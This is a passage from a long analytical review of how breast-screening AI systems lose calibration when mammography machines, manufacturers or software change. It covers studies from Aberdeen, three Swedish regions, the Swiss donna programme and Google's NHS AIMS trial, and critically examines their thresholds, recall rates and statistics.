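If AI companies let users change the threshold, screening centres could in theory recalibrate the AI themselves. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* warns that many centres would struggle to collect enough data or would lack the technical skills.

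The threshold for the upgraded software in Aberdeen was based on 97 cancers. At the centre's detection rate, finding that many would take about 12,000 examinations, or eight months of screening, even if every machine were upgraded on the same day. Even with that many cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Waiting for later screens to confirm which women were healthy would add another three years, and by then the machines might well have new software again.

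The Aberdeen team suggested a national framework for validating AI systems, with representative national datasets to help set thresholds. Each centre would then not have to collect its own cancer cases, provided the datasets included its machine model and software version. Local skill may not be enough. Aberdeen could not recalibrate Mia a second time before GEMINI began, even though it had done so once and had the company's support.

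## Three Swedish regions: a threshold set on one manufacturer and used on another

Mia's preset threshold failed in Aberdeen because Kheiron had not set it on images like Aberdeen's. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a Swedish team (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this kind of mistake. They set thresholds for three AI systems on deliberately unrepresentative images, then applied them to other images. Such tests are rare. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites two studies that directly compared AI risk scores across manufacturers, and both found that the scores were calibrated differently.

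### How the team set the thresholds

The images came from VAI-B, a platform for testing commercial AI systems on hospital images that the companies cannot see (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, *VAI-B*, 2023). Three regions supplied them. Östergötland used Philips machines, and Södermanland and Västmanland used GE. The AI systems were Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen. They appear in the results as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3, with no key to which is which.

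The two manufacturers' machines form images quite differently. Philips' *MicroDose mammography SI* describes a slim detector, with elements 50 micrometres wide, that scans across the breast and counts X-ray photons one by one. Philips says it eliminates 95% of scattered radiation. GE's machines use a flat detector with elements twice as wide.

The procedure had five steps:

1. The team collected 7,790 examinations from 6,028 women with breast cancer, all taken in the three years before diagnosis. They added 38,509 examinations from 27,422 women who stayed free of breast cancer for at least three years.
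2. They copied the healthy examinations until cancers were about as rare as they assumed them to be in screening, at roughly 7 per 1,000 examinations.
3. They took the radiologists' cancer detection rate from double reading, 4.08 per 1,000, as the target. For each AI system, they found the threshold that reached this rate in the calibration set.
4. They applied that threshold to a different set of examinations.
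5. They compared the results with those of a threshold set on the second set itself.

The copying in step 2 seems sound in principle. The team had every examination from 2017, and the radiologists' results in the copied data for that year closely matched their results in the full data.

The simulation assumes that AI replaces the radiologists, so a false positive is a healthy woman's examination that the AI flags. In Sweden, a flag from either reader leads to a consensus discussion. In Cossío and colleagues' data, only about 3.4% of examinations with a final decision ended in recall.

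### What the wrong manufacturer's threshold does

The table gives results per 1,000 examinations, of which about 7 belong to women diagnosed with cancer within three years.

| AI system | Images | Cancers found, own threshold | Cancers found, other manufacturer's threshold | False positives, own threshold | False positives, other manufacturer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | GE | 4.1 | 2.9 (−30%) | 136 | 30 (−78%) |
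| AI-2 | GE | 4.1 | 3.6 (−13%) | 152 | 92 (−39%) |
| AI-3 | GE | 4.1 | 2.8 (−33%) | 153 | 46 (−70%) |
| AI-1 | Philips | 4.1 | 5.4 (+33%) | 42 | 226 (+442%) |
| AI-2 | Philips | 4.1 | 4.5 (+11%) | 62 | 100 (+63%) |
| AI-3 | Philips | 4.1 | 5.4 (+33%) | 37 | 200 (+436%) |

With a threshold set on GE machines, AI-1 would flag almost a quarter of the examinations from Philips machines. A centre would notice that within days. AI-1 would detect some additional cancers, with about 135 extra false positives for each one.

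The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. With a threshold set on Philips machines, AI-1 would flag 3.3% of the examinations on GE machines, almost the same as the usual Swedish recall rate, but it would miss 59% of the cancers instead of 42%.

The cancer counts in the table may be too low. In the complete 2017 data, 21 of every 1,000 examinations were of women diagnosed with cancer within three years, three times the rate in the simulation. The number of cancers gained or lost could therefore be about three times as large, though the percentages would stay the same and the false positives would hardly change.

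The published margins of error are also too narrow. For the 442% increase, the 95% confidence interval is 437% to 447%. That interval was calculated from only 7,663 healthy examinations on Philips machines, with about 50 copies of each counted as if they came from different women. The increase is certainly large, but there were too few examinations to estimate it that precisely.

### More than a threshold failure

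Setting a separate threshold for each manufacturer does not make AI systems perform equally well on both manufacturers' images. The three AI systems produced 136 to 153 false positives on GE images when detecting 4.1 cancers, but only 37 to 62 on Philips images when detecting the same number. All three also had a significantly higher AUC on Philips images.

The effect on the scores is clearer when each AI system uses one threshold, set on the whole collection, for both manufacturers. AI-1 then flagged 9.2% of healthy examinations on Philips machines and 5.9% on GE machines. AI-3 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 8.8% on Philips and 7.7% on GE, while AI-2 flagged fewer on Philips (7.4%) than on GE (9.4%). A centre therefore could not correct for a Philips machine by moving every AI system's threshold in the same direction.

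The three AI systems' results were more consistent for cancers. At the shared threshold, AI-1 and AI-3 both flagged 67% of cancers on Philips images and 47% on GE images, and AI-2 flagged 60% and 51%. Most of the difference between the manufacturers' thresholds therefore comes from the cancers, so it matters whether the cancers in the two groups were equally hard to find.

### Cancers from one manufacturer, healthy women from the other

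An AI system's AUC can also change without the system getting better or worse, if the women with cancer and the healthy women in a test set were imaged on different manufacturers' machines. In the earlier made-up example, the AUC stayed at 0.96 when a machine added half a point to every score. If only the women with cancer are imaged on that machine, the gap between the average scores grows from 2.5 to 3, and the AUC rises to 0.98. If only the healthy women are imaged on it, the gap shrinks to 2 and the AUC falls to 0.92.

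Schurz and colleagues produced both distortions with real images. Combining Philips cancers with healthy GE examinations significantly raised the AUC, and the reverse combination lowered it. The combinations also changed the number of false positives needed to find 4.1 cancers per 1,000. For AI-1, the number was 65 in the full collection, 24 with Philips cancers and healthy GE examinations, and 226 with the reverse. For AI-3, it was 79, 41 and 200. AI-2's number varied much less, at 89, 89 and 100, probably because AI-2 scored healthy women higher on GE machines, which offset its higher scores for cancers on Philips machines.

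The full collection has a mild form of the same problem, although the team treats it as representative. Philips machines produced 35% of the cancer examinations but only 20% of the healthy ones. In the complete 2017 data, the shares were 43% and 48%. A program that only recognised Philips images would have an AUC of 0.58 on the full collection. The team matched the numbers of healthy women and cancers for each calendar year, but that did not balance the manufacturers.

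### Compared with errors in age, density and year

The team also set thresholds on an unrepresentative mix of women or years and applied them to the full collection. Breast density runs from category A, the least dense, to category D, the most dense.

| Calibration set | Change in cancers found | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40–49 only | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Cancers in women up to 55, healthy women over 55 | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
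| Density C and D only | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| Density A and B only | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% |
| Late cancers, early healthy examinations | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Early cancers, late healthy examinations | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |

All three AI systems did worse on younger women, who tend to have denser breasts. Reaching the target detection rate among women in their forties requires a lower threshold, which then flags too many older women.

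The manufacturer had the largest effect on AI-1 and AI-3 but not on AI-2, although Schurz and colleagues conclude that it did on all three systems. A threshold set on women in their forties more than tripled AI-2's false positives, whereas a threshold set on another manufacturer's images raised them by 63% at most.

The weighting probably caused some of the smaller changes in the table. After the copying, there were 7.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the full collection but 7.0 in each subset. The team set every threshold to detect 4.08 cancers per 1,000, which meant catching 54% of the cancers in the full collection and 58% in a subset. A threshold from a subset would therefore increase detection by 7% or 8% even if the women in it were representative. When the team left out only density D, about 3% of the healthy examinations, detection rose by 6% to 7% for every system, so that increase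 may have nothing to do with density. The comparison between GE and Philips doesn't have this problem, because both subsets had 7.0 cancers per 1,000.

The team acknowledges that the effect of examination year is largely due to equipment. Among the late cancer examinations, 41% came from Philips machines and another 46% from the GE Senographe Pristina. Of the 7,266 early healthy examinations, eight came from Philips machines and none from a Pristina. The AI systems therefore had to distinguish cancers imaged mostly on new machines from healthy breasts imaged on old ones.

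This combination lowered the AUC, even though pairing Philips cancers with healthy GE examinations had raised it. Something else must have outweighed the Philips effect. GE's change of model is an obvious candidate, but the study did not test it separately.

### Were the women similar enough?

Schurz and colleagues argue that differences between the women are not the main explanation for the manufacturer results, because age, breast density and the ratio of cancers to healthy women were similar across the regions, but their own figures vary more between regions than this suggests.

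| | Östergötland (Philips) | Södermanland (GE) | Västmanland (GE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy examinations with density C or D | 40% | 34% | 29% |
| Healthy examinations at age 40–49 | 31% | 31% | 19% |
| Healthy examinations per cancer examination | 2.8 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Examinations per woman with cancer | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.27 |

The differences in age and density strengthen the team's case. Women in Östergötland had the densest breasts, and at least as many of them were in their forties as in the other regions. This should have made their images harder for the AI systems, but the systems did better there.

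However, the density figures depend on the machines, because they come from Lunit's software, one of the three systems under test, reading the same images. Hickman and colleagues showed that a density model can fail badly on another manufacturer's images, though they had trained theirs on images from only one. In Norway, software put 6.7% of Hologic examinations but only 3.3% of Siemens examinations in the highest density category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. Comparing density readings would therefore not prove whether the women had similar breasts.

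The last row of the table is a bigger problem. The team included every examination from the three years before diagnosis, so some women contributed both the examination at which radiologists found the cancer and an earlier one, when the cancer was harder to see or not yet there. These earlier examinations made up about 27% of all cancer examinations on GE machines and about 15% on Philips machines.

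A rough calculation shows how much the extra examinations could matter. Suppose an AI system flagged none of them and did equally well on the rest with both manufacturers. If it flagged 67% of all the cancer examinations on Philips machines, it would flag 57% on GE machines. AI-1 and AI-3 flagged only 47% on GE machines, so the extra examinations could explain at most about half of the gap between manufacturers. For AI-2, the same calculation predicts 52% on GE machines and the actual figure was 51%, so the extra examinations could explain nearly all of its gap.

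The cancer and healthy examinations in the Philips collection are also unevenly spread over time. The early years include 440 cancer examinations but only eight healthy ones. In the late years, the image headers list the machine model as L50 for the women with cancer and MDM 1.5 for the healthy women. This may be only a difference in labelling, but if the machines did differ, that could partly explain the high AUC on Philips images.

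An English comparison gives another reason to doubt that Philips images are generally easier for AI. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well four algorithms predicted cancers over the next five years from 112,621 mammograms that showed no cancer at screening. The mammograms came from two screening services, one using Philips machines and the other GE. For three algorithms, the AUCs on the two manufacturers' images were within 0.02 of each other. The fourth did worse on Philips images, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with about 0.68 on GE.

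Each woman in the English study contributed only one mammogram, so repeated examinations could not distort the comparison. But the study predicted future cancers from apparently clear images, which is a different task from finding cancers that are already visible. It also set thresholds by taking a fixed share of the highest scores, such as the top 4%, instead of applying one manufacturer's threshold to the other. A stable AUC therefore does not rule out threshold errors like those in Sweden. Philips machines also stood out in the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues.

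The Swedish results are strong evidence that a threshold set on one manufacturer's machines can fail on another's. At least for AI-1, the healthy women's results at the shared threshold support this without relying on the cancers. The sizes of the errors are less reliable, because they reflect both the difference in machines and a different mix of cancers.

### Two regions with the same manufacturer

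Södermanland and Västmanland both used GE machines, yet the AUC of each of the three AI systems differed significantly between the regions. Schurz and colleagues suggest this was because machine models and software versions were unevenly distributed across women with cancer and healthy women in the two regions.

Within each region, software versions were distributed fairly evenly between cancer and healthy examinations. For example, 53% of Södermanland's cancer examinations and 56% of its healthy ones came from GE Essential machines with software version 54.11. None of Västmanland's examinations came from machines with that version. The difference in software between the regions therefore seems a more likely cause than an imbalance within either region.

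Differences between the women screened could be part of the explanation here too. Västmanland had far fewer examinations of healthy women in their forties and fewer repeated examinations of women with cancer, and both differences should have made its images easier to classify.

The team also mentions differences in exposure settings as a possible cause, citing the phantom pilot by Tingberg and colleagues. The larger experiment by Alström and colleagues makes this less likely for ordinary clinical settings, although it did not test GE or Philips machines.

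Schurz and colleagues recommend recalibrating AI systems after any change of screening equipment. Their data support this best for a change of manufacturer, and only for GE and Philips, since no region used Hologic or Siemens. They did not analyse software versions or acquisition settings separately, so the study cannot show how large an error a new model or a software update would cause by itself. The images also end in April 2019, because the study needed three years of follow-up, and centres may have changed both machines and software since then.

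## Eastern Switzerland: one threshold for three machines

Blum and colleagues found a mismatch in a working screening programme, whereas Schurz and colleagues created theirs on purpose. The programme, called donna, invites women aged 50 to 69 in several Swiss cantons every two years. Its sites in the canton of St. Gallen used three models of machine: the Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, the GE Senographe Pristina and the Philips MicroDose L50. The AI system was ProFound AI 3.1, from the US company iCAD, and its licence covered all three.

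The team ran ProFound on 22,673 examinations done at six sites in 2022 and 2023. Screening had found cancer in 115 of the women. Another 15 had interval cancers, diagnosed within a year of the screen.

Routine quality control did not reveal that the AI scores would differ. *Jahresbericht donna 2023* (Bielenberg, Blum and Eichenberger, 2024) reports that technical monitoring of the canton's six machines found no relevant problems that year. All 27 radiographers also met the programme's standard for image quality.

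### Much lower scores on Philips machines

ProFound gives each examination a score from 0 to 100.

| Machine | Examinations | Median score, all women | Screen-detected cancers | Median score, these cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 11,773 | 10 | 62 | 75 |
| GE Pristina | 5,136 | 8 | 20 | 74 |
| Philips L50 | 5,764 | 3 | 33 | 28 |

About two-thirds of the Philips examinations scored 4 or less, while about three-quarters of the Siemens examinations scored 4 or more. Differences between the women explain little of this. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history, previous breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screen, the mean score was 6.4 on Philips machines, 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE. Radiologists judged density by eye, so this comparison, unlike the Swedish one, does not depend on density software.

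Each site used only one machine at a time, so an effect of the site could be mistaken for an effect of the machine. But the sites belonged to one programme with the same reading rules, and local habits seem unlikely to cut scores by more than half.

The median score was 7 points lower on Philips machines than on Siemens machines across all women, but 47 points lower among women with cancer. The Philips scores look more as if the whole scale had been compressed to about a third of its length than as if every score had dropped by the same amount. Compression alone would keep the scores in the same order, so a lower threshold for Philips images would solve the problem completely.

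### What separate thresholds repaired

Blum and colleagues chose each threshold *t* to maximise the Youden index:

J(*t*) = sensitivity(*t*) + specificity(*t*) − 1

The best threshold for all the examinations together was 23. When the team calculated it separately for each machine, it was 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. In this simulation, every flagged woman is recalled without a radiologist's opinion, which would not be allowed in practice. The sensitivities below include the interval cancers.

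| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed, threshold 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 | 16 of 115 |
| Screen-detected cancers missed, own threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 | 14 of 115 |
| Sensitivity, threshold 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
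| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% | 85.4% |

The common threshold was too high for the Philips images, where ProFound missed more than a third of the cancers that the radiologists had found. It was too low for the Siemens and GE images, probably because the Philips cancers had low scores and brought it down. Women screened on Siemens machines would have had more false alarms as a result.

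Separate thresholds flagged about 1,340 fewer women overall. On Siemens machines, they flagged about 1,250 fewer women but missed two more cancers. On Philips machines, they flagged about 200 more women, including four with cancer. The total flagged was still twice the programme's current workload of difficult cases, the 6.3% of examinations sent to a consensus conference because at least one reader had concerns.

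Most of the problem with a common threshold came from including the Philips examinations. When the team left them out, the detection rate was 4.91 cancers per 1,000 women with a common threshold and 4.97 with separate thresholds for Siemens and GE, compared with 4.85 for the radiologists.

### What remained wrong on Philips machines

Even with its own threshold, ProFound missed 8 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips machines. Blum and colleagues call this performance poor and suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI system on some machines.

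The sensitivity of 77.1% somewhat overstates the problem, because the threshold chosen with the Youden index favoured specificity more on Philips than on the other machines. ProFound flagged only 8% of women without cancer on Philips, compared with 12% on Siemens and 17% on GE, and a lower threshold would have caught more cancers. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, not far below the 87.7% on Siemens and 86.8% on GE.

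But a lower threshold would also have flagged more women without cancer. The highest value of J on Philips images was 0.69, so a sensitivity of 90% would have meant flagging at least 21% of these women. On GE images, ProFound reached that sensitivity while flagging 17%.

The mix of cancers also makes ProFound's result on Philips machines look better by comparison. Siemens machines had 12 of the 15 interval cancers, and ProFound missed five of those, which lowered its sensitivity on Siemens. Among screen-detected cancers alone, ProFound missed 24% on Philips machines and 7% on the other two together. ProFound probably lost some discrimination on Philips machines, in addition to the threshold failure, but 33 cancers are too few to show how much.

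### The same score with two meanings

Among women who scored 23 or more, 2.4% of those screened on Siemens machines had cancer, compared with 8.0% on Philips. The median score for screen-detected cancers on Philips machines was 28, which was below the best threshold for Siemens.

This is a problem for radiologists because iCAD designed ProFound for them to consult while they read. Eleven radiologists read the examinations from St. Gallen and two other cantons in 2023, and Blum and colleagues note that readers typically see images from several machines. A radiologist used to Siemens scores might see a score of 20 on a Philips examination and dismiss a shadow that deserved a second look. Blum and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and of confirmation bias, where the score reinforces what the reader already thinks, but they measured neither.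 Two years earlier, in *Der mögliche Nutzen künstlicher Intelligenz in einem organisierten bevölkerungsbezogenen Screeningprogramm*, Morant, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) had listed the effect of AI results on radiologists and consensus conferences among the open questions.

The programme began a pilot with AI at a few of its sites in summer 2023, according to Bielenberg and colleagues. At the time, radiologists in consensus conferences could see ProFound's numbers but not its marks on the image, so they had little to check the numbers against. The programme planned to add the marks.

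By 2025, ProFound was acting as a third reader. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report that the programme sends examinations scoring above 55 to the consensus conference. The programme chose this threshold from local data so that no more than 15% of all examinations would need discussion.

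A single threshold of 55 for every machine would protect women very unevenly. In Blum's data, about three-quarters of the screen-detected cancers on Siemens machines scored 56 or more, while three-quarters of those on Philips machines scored 45 or less. Two radiologists still read every examination, so a low score would not by itself mean a missed cancer. But women screened on Philips machines would benefit much less from the third reader.

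Separate thresholds would help, but they complicate the software and don't change the raw numbers shown on the screen. Blum and colleagues say that a single threshold might be more practical, and that programmes could consider buying the same machines for all their sites. That would remove the largest differences, although results still differed between Aberdeen's five identical machines when they ran different software versions.

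### How far the numbers can be trusted

The difference in scores is the best-supported result, because it is based on thousands of examinations from each machine. The results for missed cancers are much less precise. On Philips machines, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 81% with the common threshold and from 60% to 90% with the separate one.

Blum and colleagues describe the drop in cancer detection on Philips machines as not statistically significant, but by their own counts it appears to be significant at the common threshold. ProFound missed 12 cancers that the radiologists had found and flagged two that the radiologists had missed. If each were equally likely to miss a cancer that the other caught, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. With the separate threshold, the split was 8 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur about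 11% of the time.

The thresholds are also uncertain. Raising a threshold improves specificity without reducing sensitivity until it passes the score of a woman with cancer, so the best threshold always coincides with one such woman's score. The GE threshold of 30 depends on 21 cancers, each accounting for almost five percentage points of sensitivity, and replacing one of these women with another could have changed the threshold a lot.

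The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, because there were too few cancers to divide between two sets. On those data, a machine's own threshold could not have a lower Youden index than the common threshold of 23, because 23 was one of the options. The improvement would therefore probably be smaller in new patients. The team got similar results from 10,000 random resamples, but these were drawn from the same women and did not test the thresholds on others.

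The simulation assumes that every cancer ProFound flagged would have been diagnosed after recall. This is too generous, because the programme had recalled five of the 15 women with interval cancers and still not found the disease. If interval cancers are not counted, ProFound's detection rate with separate thresholds falls from the published 4.9 to 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women.

One year of follow-up has the opposite effect. Subelack and colleagues found that 75 of 119 interval cancers from the programme's first decade appeared in the second year after screening. In that proportion, the 15 interval cancers in Blum's study would become about 41 by the next screen, and the radiologists' sensitivity would fall from 88% to about 74%. If ProFound flagged a third of the extra cancers, its sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 77%. That would be slightly higher than the radiologists' sensitivity,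 but ProFound would flag four times as many women as they recalled.

### Differences between the readers, and possible causes

The radiologists' results also varied by machine. They found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women on Philips, 5.3 on Siemens and 3.9 on GE, differences that chance could explain. They sent 8.2% of the Philips examinations to a consensus conference, compared with 5.4% of the Siemens ones. If they were more cautious with Philips images, they may have found fainter cancers there, which any AI system would score lower. The Philips cancers were slightly larger on average, but more of them were at an early stage (76% were in situ or stage I, against 60% on Siemens). Such differences between the cancers might explain a few of ProFound's misses, but they could not explain the low scores of healthy women.

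Blum and colleagues think the most likely cause is a lack of Philips images in ProFound's training data. An iCAD executive told them the company had trained it on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That fits the results, and Hickman's mixed model suggests that training on more manufacturers would help. But iCAD has not published the details, and nobody has retrained ProFound to test this. The photon-counting detector, the image processing and the dose are also possible causes.

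The three AI systems in the Swedish study ranked women better on Philips images than on GE ones, so not all AI systems have this problem with Philips machines. Rothwell and colleagues tested four risk algorithms in England, including one from iCAD, but they published the results under code names, so readers cannot tell whether iCAD's was the one that did worse on Philips images.

Running several AI systems on the same Swiss examinations would help to show whether the results reflect a weakness in ProFound or something unusual about the images. A project described in the University of St.Gallen's *The Optimal Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Swiss Mammography Screening Programmes* is due to compare several systems on women from the programme by November 2027.

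### Examinations that the AI system could not read

The study began with 28,016 examinations. The team excluded 4,256 because they came from a site whose machine was incompatible with ProFound until September 2023. ProFound could not process another 485 because of technical problems or missing images. Together, these were 17% of the total.

Leaving out the 4,741 women is reasonable for measuring how accurate the scores are, but it overstates how well a programme that relied on the AI system would do. At the programme's usual detection rate, about 24 of these women would have cancers that screening could find. With separate thresholds, ProFound flagged 101 of the study's 115 screen-detected cancers, or 88%. Counting the other 24 as not flagged would lower the figure to 73%.

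Excluding images can also make machines look more alike than they are, because the images that an AI system rejects may be those least like its training data. In the study by Subelack and colleagues, ProFound could read only 119 of 242 examinations from women with interval cancers, because some of the programme's older machines were incompatible. The results therefore describe the newer equipment.

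Researchers can sometimes fix such images. In Rothwell's study, the four algorithms at first failed on between 0% and 1% of mammograms, and the team made some of these usable by changing or deleting entries in the file headers. A screening centre would have to make the same changes to match the published results.

An outright rejection is probably the safer failure for patients, because the centre knows that it has no AI score and can have two people read the images. ProFound instead accepted the Philips images and scored each one, and the programme and its radiologists did not at first know that those scores were so much lower.

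## Google's system in the NHS: a score shift found at live deployment

In London, researchers ran Google's AI system on new screening examinations but, unlike in Switzerland, did not show the results to the women or the readers of their mammograms. Within two weeks, the researchers could see that the system was recommending recall too often.

Google had tested an earlier version of the system in the US and the UK. McKinney and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020) that it produced fewer false positives than human readers, by 5.7 percentage points in the US and 1.2 in the UK. The UK test covered almost 26,000 women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. McKinney and colleagues also trained a version on UK women alone and ran it on US women. Google DeepMind (2020) describes this as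 a test of whether the system could generalise across populations.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues published the newer study, AIMS, in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026. They ran version 1.2 of the system on stored mammograms from five NHS screening services and then on new ones at two.

### A threshold for each screening service

The stored mammograms came from 125,000 women aged 50 to 70, screened in 2015 and 2016. Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), reports that 115,973 women remained after exclusions. The services used three different workflows, which varied in whether the second reader could see the first reader's opinion and in the rules for arbitration. The researchers set a separate threshold for each service to allow for differences in both the women and the workflow.

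In a companion study at two London services, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), Google used 10,000 cases from each service to choose the threshold. It followed rules that the research team had agreed in advance to balance sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. The team then removed all examinations of the women in those cases from the test data. Google said it would calibrate the system this way before clinical use at any NHS service.

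Ten thousand cases are enough to set a recall rate of 6.5% with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If the cases had the same mix as the main study, they would also include about 170 women diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, whereas Aberdeen had only 97 cancers for its upgraded software.

Like Transpara, the system bases an examination's score on its most suspicious area. One harmless speck that looks more suspicious on a new machine can therefore push a healthy woman's score over the threshold.

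The study's public registry entry (ISRCTN, 2022) limits the study to images from Hologic, Siemens and GE machines. Warren and colleagues report the mix of machines at the two London services, in the system's training data and across the NHS programme.

| Manufacturer | Training images | First London service | Second London service | NHS machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 88.7% | 100% | 88.4% | 52% |
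| GE | 9.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 31% |
| Siemens | 0.9% | 0% | 10.4% | 16% |
| Philips | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Fujifilm | – | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The London data provide almost no evidence about the system's performance on images from GE machines, which make up nearly a third of the NHS total. Relative to human readers, the system did worse on Siemens images than on Hologic images in both the main study and the companion study. That fits the shortage of Siemens training images, but the evidence is thin. In the companion study, replacing the second reader with AI lowered sensitivity on Siemens images by 5.7 percentage points, or two of 35 cancers.

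### More cancers and more false alarms

The system flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first human reader flagged 7.54. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for the system and 43.7% for the reader, and a specificity of 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen three years later, many of which no reader could have seen at the time.

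By these figures, the system flagged about 210 more women with cancer than the first reader, and about 1,000 more women without cancer. In Imperial College London's announcement, O'Hare credits AI with significantly fewer false positives. That may be true for women attending their first screen, where the system recalled 39.3% fewer women than the human reader, but it cannot be true for the whole group if the system's specificity was lower than the first reader's.

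The system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, though it probably flagged some of them by chance. At the two London services, it flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. A lower threshold would add more cancers flagged by chance.

The system's sensitivity and specificity were very similar at the two London services, even though the human readers at the second flagged many more healthy women. The first service sends a case to arbitration only if the readers disagree, while the second sends every recall. Using AI as the second reader raised the arbitration rate from 3.9% to 9.4% at the first service but only from 11.3% to 13.8% at the second. A threshold that suits one service's workflow may therefore send too many cases to arbitration at another, even if the images are identical.

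### Too many recalls in the first two weeks

The second phase ran at 12 sites in two London screening services, run by Imperial College Healthcare and St George's. ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022) describes it as a read-only, "silent" installation, designed so that the AI output could not influence care. The Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) Part C* says that feasibility and safety had to be fully assessed before any use that affected patients.

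Enrolment ran from 27 November 2023 to 28 January 2024. The researchers originally planned to start in September 2022, and the registry shows six changes to the start date. Each delay gives a centre more time to change its equipment after the AI system has been calibrated.

The system processed 9,266 examinations, although the registry lists 10,875 enrolled women. Many of the remaining women probably had examinations that the system was not designed to read, such as those showing implants or with more than four images. Exclusions for these reasons removed 8.7% of women in the companion study.

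Imperial College London told the public that the run would test technical feasibility and "won't be testing how well the system performs". But the registered measures included the AI recall rate, and the researchers had a target for it. O'Hare reports that in the first two weeks, the AI recall rate was above both the target and the human readers' rate.

Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026), which carries a Sky News report, reports a doubling. This refers to the system's recall recommendations, since it could not recall anyone itself. A doubling does not require a large change in scores. If healthy women's scores are normally distributed and the system usually flags 5.7% of them, a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations would double that share. The gap between Leeds and Aberdeen was about three times as large.

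The rate probably did not stay doubled at both services for the whole two months. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system's specificity in the live run was statistically equivalent to the first reader's, which would be unlikely if it had flagged twice as many healthy women throughout. The rate may have doubled only in the early weeks, or at only one of the services.

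Recall rates gave a quick warning because they can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. If the examinations were spread evenly over time, about 2,000 took place in the first two weeks. At the expected rate of 6.5%, the system would flag 130 of these women, and at double that rate it would flag 260, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Screening the same 2,000 women would find fewer than 20 cancers. The system also finished its reading a median of 17.7 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading took more than two days, so the researchers could have seen the system's recall rate before the human one was available.

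### Was a change of machine the cause?

Sky News blames new equipment, reporting that recall rates doubled when staff changed the machine they used to take the images. Xi and Golden describe only a "distribution shift" between historical training data and modern clinical data, which could include changes in the women screened as well as the machines. O'Hare gives no cause.

A change in acquisition is the most likely explanation, but these accounts do not establish it. In Aberdeen, the dates of the jumps on separate machines pointed to the software upgrade. The London excess was already present in the first two weeks, which left little or no earlier live data for comparison, so the baseline is images taken seven or eight years before. In that time the services could have changed machines, software, exposure settings and staff, and the women attending had changed too.

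A higher proportion of first screens cannot be the main reason the system flagged more women than the human readers did, because on first screens it had flagged fewer than they did.

Case selection in the retrospective test might explain a little more. The registered plan left out healthy women who had no clear screen about three years later. A live run includes them, and Sharma's team had argued that these women's examinations are typically the hardest for AI. But including them could hardly double the recall rate. If the retrospective data left out a fifth of women and the system flagged 6.5% of the rest, it would have to flag 39% of those left out to bring the overall rate to 13%.

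If the machines caused the shift, the manufacturer need not have changed. In the companion study, all of the first London service's images and almost 90% of the second's came from Hologic machines, and in Aberdeen new software alone had been enough to cause a shift. The researchers could test this explanation by plotting the scores separately for each machine and software version, including older images from the same services.

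### Resetting the threshold from the recall rate

The researchers adjusted the thresholds during the run, using the recall rates they were monitoring. In its simplest form, this means choosing the threshold *t* so that

share of recent examinations with a score of at least *t* = target recall rate

For example, with 1,000 recent examinations and a target recall rate of 6.5%, the new threshold would be the 65th highest score. Because 1,000 examinations is a small sample, the true recall rate at that threshold could easily be 5% or 8%, which is a good reason to adjust the threshold in steps, as the researchers did.

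Even after the adjustment, the AI recall rate stayed above the human readers' rate. The retrospective figures imply that the system had flagged about 6.5% of all women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader, so some excess was normal and does not mean that the adjustment failed.

A correct recall rate does not guarantee that the system still catches the same cancers. In the made-up example from the start, the system recalled 5% of healthy women and caught 80% of cancers. If a new machine adds 0.36 to every score, false alarms double to 10%, and raising the threshold by 0.36 restores both original figures. But if the machine raises only the healthy women's scores, the same correction brings false alarms back to 5% and cuts the share of cancers caught to 69%. The recall rate would be almost the same in both cases.

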